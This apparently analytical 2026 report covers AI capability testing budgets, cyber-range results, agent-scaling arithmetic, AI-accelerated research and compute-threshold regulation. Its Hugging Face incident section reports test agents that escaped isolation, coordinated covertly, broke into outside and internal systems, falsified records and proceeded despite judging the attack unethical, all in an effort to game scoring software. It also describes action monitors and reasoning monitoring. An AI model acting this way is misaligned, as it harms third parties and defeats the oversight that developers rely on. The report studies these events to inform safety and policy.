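McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as level if it rose by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. Gains in software look small because testers already use large budgets there. AISI found that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. A model giving medical advice can't test its answers that way.

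Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, so a low inference budget understates their abilities more than those of older models. They used fewer tokens than older models on only four of the six benchmarks compared. Results also depended on how a test divided its budget. Splitting the same total among ten separate attempts raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved at least once from 42% to 61%, but hardly helped in mathematics or software engineering. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with a single long one.

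The reason an attempt ended shows whether a larger budget might have helped. Without feedback, at least 92% of attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound because the study used a single, deliberately simple software setup. The 12 FrontierMath tasks are too few for firm conclusions, and newer models may have seen some of them in training. The spread in gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam was also nearly as large as the average gain. The general finding that the inference budget affects results is much more reliable than any one of these numbers.

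### Successive models on a simulated network attack

AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and starts after the intruder has gained access. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have correctly shown that no model could complete it within that budget, but would have badly understated the danger.

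Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The costs in the table come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and all results are for runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Progress on average | Complete attacks | Cost of a full-length run |
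|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps | None | About $85 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 of 32 steps | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | None reported | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None reported | $1.19 |

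Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that AISI had at first credited GPT-5.5 with two complete attacks. The rise from three to six for Mythos Preview could be partly chance, but the newer version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed, so some of the improvement was probably real. Both versions had the same name, so a test result should specify the exact version as well as the budget.

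Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, was more sceptical of the April results. The best Opus 4.6 run completed 22 steps in ten hours for about $80, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token. At that ratio, a full-length run would cost about $425, and with three successes in ten attempts, a complete attack would cost around $1,400. That is expensive for a test of a weakly defended network, but much less than 20 hours of expert work on many networks at once would cost.

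AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

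GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $2.30 per million tokens, far below the list price of $8 for new input, so most of the tokens were probably stored text that the model read again. The fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

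Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no people were defending the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), because better software, larger budgets or human help could improve them. This is compatible with the test being easier than a real attack, because it concerns how hard AISI pushed the models rather than how difficult the target was.

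### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics shows the effect of an inference budget without defenders complicating the result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the others solved none.

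Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, Astra solved five problems. It solved one of them in all six attempts, for $47 to $271 each time, and two others in only one of three attempts each, for $363 and $617. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

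Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the cost per solution in the benchmark run at about $10,000 (68 attempts at $300 each, divided by two successes). Across all attempts, it was at least $44,000. They conclude that spending more finds more solutions, though changes in the setup make it impossible to say how much of the gain came from spending alone.

Even the score of two depended on which prices were used. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software calculated its costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra had also solved a third problem in the same run, but this cost $405 at the correct prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score, though the price correction did not change the model's ability.

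Requiring a formal proof probably lowers the score too. One earlier AI proof of an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. A claim in early September that AI could solve only two would have been out of date within two months.

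### The same model with different software

A model's score can be limited by its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test, rather than by its inference budget. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

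The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 for the whole test compared with $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", so preserving its earlier work mattered far more than longer reasoning.

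ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, confused the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that changing two settings tripled Sol's score.

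For a safety test, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because an attacker has no reason to use the neutral harness and will probably choose whatever software works best.

### How a test can overstate the danger

Generous tests can also overstate what a model would do outside them. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's answers was correct, but a user without an answer key may not know which one to trust. When they scored only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

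Automatic feedback is fairly realistic for some hacking but much less so for open-ended expert work. Someone trying to make a biological weapon could not have a program check each answer within seconds, so success in tests with instant checking is a poor guide to that risk.

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that failures have no consequences. But suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the defenders to shut the attacker out with probability q. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

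p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If p is 5% and q is 20%, the chance is only 21%, however much the attacker can spend.

Current cyber ranges mostly don't test whether a model can avoid detection, since they don't penalise it for setting off an alarm. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found in June that AI systems varied greatly from run to run, struggled with long attacks and left warning signs when facing defences. The Astra models' unbroken record on Zero Energy suggests that models have become more consistent and better at long attacks, but there is less sign that they have become better at avoiding detection. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

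The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* likewise cautions that tests in artificial environments give a limited picture of real use. However, detection protects a particular target better than it protects society. A spy who wants a specific company's research has only one target, but a criminal shut out of one company can try the next, and in the example above would expect to get into about one in five.

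More attempts do not always reveal more ability. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath and rules out the possibility that 100 more attempts would solve many more problems. In the June study, GPT-5 was also one of the two models whose FrontierMath scores levelled off early. A tester has much better grounds for saying that a model can't do a task when the model's score has stopped rising over a wide range of budgets and with good software.

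### Choosing a budget for a danger threshold

AI companies set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities and use test results to decide when a model has crossed one. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published four weeks later when the model was released, said that Astra had reached Critical.

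"Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard when a test has a limited budget. Success proves that the model has the ability in those conditions, but the model's failure with one budget and set of software does not prove that it lacks the ability. A company that waits for a clear success may act too late. But almost nothing can be ruled out with complete certainty, so the company still has to say how much testing is enough.

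Irregular has proposed using cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as a guide. It is high for very small budgets because few attempts work, and rises again for very large ones because the model wastes tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the most economical for an attacker.

This budget can be too low for a safety test. In AISI's example, a 5% success rate with 2 million tokens means 40 million tokens per success, while a 30% rate with 50 million means up to 167 million, so many short attempts appear more efficient. But an average over many tasks hides those that no short attempt can solve, such as The Last Ones. AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped solving new tasks.

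The right budget also depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues suggest reporting results across a wide range of budgets, to cover both what almost anyone could do and what would take a well-funded group. At $168 a run, an attack like the one on Zero Energy is within reach of most criminals if they can get an equally capable model without safeguards. Only an organised group or a government is likely to be able to afford the $220,000 that Epoch AI spent on the Erdős problems, which would pay for about 1,300 such runs.

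An inference budget chosen to match today's criminals will soon be too small because prices are falling. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 to $168 between two models released less than three months apart. Costs fall mainly when new models appear, so a test of one model stays roughly valid for that model. But a conclusion that the ability itself is too expensive to worry about needs a date and an early review.

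Results can also differ considerably depending on whether the limit is set in tokens or dollars. One full-length run by Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones costs as much as about 70 runs by DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek runs would not get as far, but the model's safeguards would not stop someone who had downloaded it. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, which suggests roughly when to repeat the test.

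### What independent testing costs

A single run is usually affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 for one model. The total grows with the number of models, versions, harnesses and budgets, and each further gain of the same size costs more than the last. A single full test on ARC-AGI-3 or the Erdős problems costs around $20,000 or more, which is little for a company like OpenAI but a lot for a university group.

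AISI hopes to predict the results of runs with large inference budgets from runs with smaller ones, but does not yet know how well this will work. Extrapolation is most likely to fail when a model suddenly gets past a step that had stopped all its shorter attempts, which is also when the result matters most.

The hardest tests can cost more to build than to run. The twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used perhaps $2,000 of tokens, but AISI took five months to design, build and secure the range. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but two did the first time AISI used it. Outside testers also need the developer's help to examine a closed model with its safeguards off, so more money alone would not make them fully independent.

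Testing also has to be secure. In August, AISI reported that agents had acted against real people during a cyber test, far beyond their assigned task. AISI had given the agents internet access to make the test more realistic, because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after introducing the tighter internet controls and live monitoring described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

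## 2026: thousands of copies running at once

Most safety tests examine one run of a model at a time. But a company with enough chips to train a model can run a very large number of copies at once, because the same chips can do inference and every copy uses the same parameters.

### From one training run to a million agents

The 2N rule gives the number of copies. If the chips together perform F useful operations a second, the model has N active parameters and each agent writes r tokens a second, then

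number of agents = F / (2 × N × r)

A company with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at the worked example's training speed. Chips do less arithmetic per second when they write text than when they train. At an assumed quarter of the training rate, each chip would perform 10^14 useful operations a second, and together they would perform 10^19. The example model has 100 billion active parameters and needs 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so the chips could produce 50 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million agents each writing 50 tokens, or about 36 words, a second. In 2.3 days they would write as many tokens as the model's training set contains.

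The calculation can also start from the training run. A run that trains on D tokens in t seconds uses 6ND / t operations a second. If the chips work at a fraction q of that speed when they write, they can run

3 × q × D / (t × r)

agents. N has dropped out, so the result doesn't depend directly on the size of the model. In the worked example, ten thousand chips get through 10 trillion tokens in about 1.5 million seconds. With q at a quarter, they could then run 100,000 agents.

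Memory limits make it hard to run a million agents on the larger cluster. The example model fills 200 gigabytes, so it has to be spread over several chips, say eight H100s with 80 gigabytes each. To write 50 tokens a second for every agent, each group of eight must read the parameters and the stored text (the KV cache) of all its agents 50 times a second. Each chip can read 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second, so after reading the parameters, the group can read about 328 gigabytes of cache at each step. A million agents means 80 per group, and each could then keep only about 12,500 tokens of text, assuming the cache size of a typical 70-billion-parameter model. If each agent kept 128,000 tokens, the whole cluster could serve about 95,000 agents. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that memory had also grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

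Agents that use tools have to read what the tools return. In the coding tasks discussed earlier, about 3% of the tokens were output and up to 7% were new input, so an agent might read more than two new tokens for each one it wrote. This would cut the million agents to about 300,000 if reading took as much chip time per token as writing, but reading is faster, so the loss would be smaller. Each agent also needs a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it runs its commands, and a million sandboxes need a lot of ordinary servers.

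Idle time raises the number of agents that a set of chips can serve. An agent needs no computation while it waits for a program to run, a web page to load or a person to reply. If agents write only a fifth of the time, and the software moves their stored text to cheaper memory while they wait, the same chips can serve five times as many. Depending on these assumptions, 100,000 chips could support from tens of thousands to a few million agents.

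### Agents that help to build AI

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If they all ran on the example model and wrote without pause, they would take up 3,000 of the 100,000 chips, though they probably spend much of their time waiting or thinking between actions. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports more than a billion agent decisions for the month. If all those decisions came from that platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds.

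Anthropic released these figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with an estimate of how much of its research AI performs. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no person in the loop. At AL3, the model does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimated that 26% of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

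OpenAI measures progress by the kind of researcher whose work its systems can do. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

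These figures describe who does the work, not how much faster it goes. To measure the speedup, METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other doubts. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that share very uncertain.

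Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

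The estimate also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little or no human help.) Adding the internal models raised an earlier company estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

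In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported much bigger gains, estimating that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, the company as a whole would speed up by less, because some work still goes at human speed. If AI made half the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, the company overall would work only 1.85 times faster. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

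Researchers disagree about how much staff productivity must rise to double overall progress. In April, when staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessed that a fivefold speedup in researchers' labour would be enough. If Redwood is right, a real twelvefold gain should have much more than doubled progress, so the polls probably overstate the gain. Under Anthropic's April estimate, a twelvefold gain is too small to explain what METR found.

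In its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which also saw a private version, judged that the public report understated the acceleration. On balance, the evidence suggests that the acceleration is real but its size is uncertain, and little of that evidence would be public if Anthropic had not invited METR in. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly complains that evidence across the field comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

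### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

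The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. To see what the models could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

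Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note asking others for a missing file |
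| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4 to 8 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the package store; OpenAI rebuilds it, which also clears the messages |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access; over the next six days agents break into an OpenAI research cluster |
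| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 to 20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), described the agents as looking for answers to the test. METR later concluded that they mainly wanted information about the scoring software. Many agents had already obtained the hidden data by a shortcut, but predicted in their written reasoning that the software would reject it because they had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the software did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

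METR found that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents with little budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group information. METR judged that the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even running for a long time. The group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, and some agents interfered with each other.

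More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but went ahead anyway. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI believes the habit of communicating came from training that taught some agents to delegate work to others.

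Testing one agent at a time would have missed most of this. The 1,200 agents were also few by the standards of a large cluster. If each had run on the example model at 50 tokens a second, their arithmetic would have taken up about 120 chips.

The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was more than they could read. They analysed them with about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, which raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute, or about 13% of the 50 million a second calculated for 100,000 chips. The analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

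### Risks before a model is released

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack, so rules that apply only once a model is on the market would not have covered it. The quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires would probably arrive too late to stop an incident that unfolds in days.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that competition would push companies to hand most of their software research to agents, which could weaken human oversight and make accidents and misuse harder to notice. It also warned that agents might sabotage safety work or set up unauthorised copies of a model inside the company. The Hugging Face incident fits the warning about oversight better than the one about sabotage and unauthorised copies. The agents evaded controls and falsified records, but METR found that their stated aim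 was to fool the scoring software, and in the cases it saw they did not mention deceiving people.

Some proposals would make companies wait before using a new model to help build its successor. According to The Decoder, METR has asked for independent investigators to examine incidents inside companies, including which training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would work. METR's own investigation of OpenAI covered neither question, and OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine.

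### The case that the test environment was at fault

Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argued that the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people in charge of them. He said that following years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented these faults, and suggested that Congress require companies to report such incidents.

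Much evidence supports this view. OpenAI had let agents without internet access use a package store that was connected to the internet and did not separate different users' activity. Its team had seen warning signs in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what the signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents also used login details that people had exposed online, and they worked partly from a computer on the cloud platform Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said that a customer had left the computer open to anyone on the internet (quoted in Willison 2026).

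Better security would probably have contained this incident, but the agents' behaviour still matters. They found and combined previously unknown weaknesses, which meeting existing standards would not have removed. Poor security also explains only how the agents could get out, not why hundreds of them joined an attack they had described as out of bounds. As models get better at finding weaknesses, a company needs stronger isolation to get the same protection.

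The dispute matters most for deciding how to prevent the next incident. If poor security was the main cause, reporting rules and stricter standards may be enough. OpenAI has adopted some of these measures by isolating its sandboxes more and tightening limits on internet access, but it is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It delayed some of its largest training runs while making these changes.

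### Deciding who can run a model

Developers can also limit harm by controlling who runs their models and with which safeguards. Anthropic, for example, offers Mythos only to vetted organisations. In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying users. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A developer can also withdraw a hosted model from everyone, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed.

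Some people in Washington suspected that the warnings about Mythos were marketing. Thallam, who heard the rumour from a Senate staff member, did not know whether Anthropic's claims were true. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack, which independently supports at least part of those claims. A restricted release can both protect the public and bring good publicity.

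The main argument for hosting is that the company can watch what a model does and stop it. Anthropic, for example, uses software to check every action by its internal agents before they carry it out. According to the company's figures, this software blocked one in 47,000 actions in August, or about 21,000. A second system looks for patterns afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. The published figures do not include the number of harmful actions that both systems missed.

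OpenAI tested its own safeguards after the July incident. Models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. Its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself and had improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight. In July, the monitoring system was not running on the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI could watch the agents because it hosted the model, but it did not connect them to the attack until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

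Withdrawing the research model worked better. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it, and even its own researchers could no longer use it. But withdrawal can't undo what a model has already done, recall answers that customers have used to train other models, or stop someone who has already stolen the parameters from running the model.

None of these controls applies once a developer publishes a model's parameters. OpenAI expects that open-weight models will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and these have recently trailed the leading models in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months. Restricted access therefore mainly gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before others can run a comparable model without restrictions.

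The cost of chips still limits how many copies a downloader can run, though not very strictly. Running 1,200 agents on the example model would take 120 chips if only the arithmetic is counted, or about 1,300 if each agent kept 128,000 tokens of text in memory. At $2 per chip-hour, that is roughly $6,000 to $60,000 a day. Few individuals would pay that much, but many companies, governments and criminal groups could. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the leading laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so plenty of suitable chips were available elsewhere. A cloud company can cut off a customer if it discovers the misuse, but it can't stop a group that has its own chips.

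## June to December 2026: proposals to replace the training test

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who had helped write the 2020 scaling-law paper, announced that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some had taken much less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, he thought outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's training compute, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He added that as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, progress could speed up even if training runs barely grow.

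The claim is the company's own, and McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training, in which reinforcement learning can now use as much compute as pretraining. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute for generating synthetic data. "Most" also allows for exceptions. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less.

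The claim is plausible, although Anthropic had filed to sell shares that autumn and so had a reason to look efficient. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the threshold debate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 would need about 5 × 10^24 by December 2026. Lack of money did not keep the models small, since on the worked example's assumptions a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026.

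### What a law at 10^26 would miss

If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic has trained models above the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and its revenue makes it a large developer. But National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that developers must publish a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold, so most of the Claude models of 2026 may have needed no report. A rival that used equally efficient methods and never started a training run above the threshold would have no duties under these laws, however capable its models were.

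The disclosure also affects plans for international agreements, many of which depend on governments watching large groups of chips. backslashN's example is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. Plan A assumed that companies could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. At the worked example's training speed, about 8,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in a year, and 800 chips could perform 10^25. Clusters of that size are much harder to find than one with 100,000 chips. But for now, their owners would also need Anthropic's methods, which are secret and took far more compute to discover than a single training run uses.

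McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 line for leaving the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports another reason from California, which did not think the attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. According to National Law Review, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls, but METR had found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scoring software. Lowering the compute line alone would therefore not have required OpenAI to report the attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had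 earlier opposed.

By December, people in Washington, in Sacramento and at the companies were discussing four main alternatives. A law could lower the compute threshold and apply it only to large companies, or it could use a test of what a model can do. It could also impose duties while a company is still building a model and using it internally, or regulate how the company divides its compute. These options can be combined, and Anthropic's leaders have supported versions of the first three.

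### A lower line for large companies

Anthropic supported SB 53's threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's June framework would cover developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would also cover a well-funded start-up with few customers, which SB 53 does not count as large.

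McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. He believed Anthropic trained more efficiently, so more of its models would fall between the old threshold and the new one. He could not check this because other laboratories keep their figures secret.

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill based on the framework, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer.

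David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected the next day. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

He has a good case against the compute threshold on its own. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million on the worked example's assumptions, and cheaper chips could cut that to a tenth in seven years. But a start-up that can just afford a $14 million run is far below $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in research spending. If the final bill keeps the size test from the June framework, most start-ups will be exempt until they are much larger. Some will grow quickly. A company with $50 million in revenue that triples every year would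 pass $500 million in a little over two years, but by then it could also afford to comply.

McCandlish's disclosure makes the size test more important. If some of the best Claude models used between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, they are in the same range as models that much smaller companies can now afford to train, and no single compute threshold can cover those Claude models while excluding the smaller companies' models.

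A lower threshold would also go out of date. If algorithms keep improving at the rate assumed in the threshold debate, a threshold of 10^25 adopted at the start of 2027 could be as outdated by mid-2029 as the 10^26 threshold is now.

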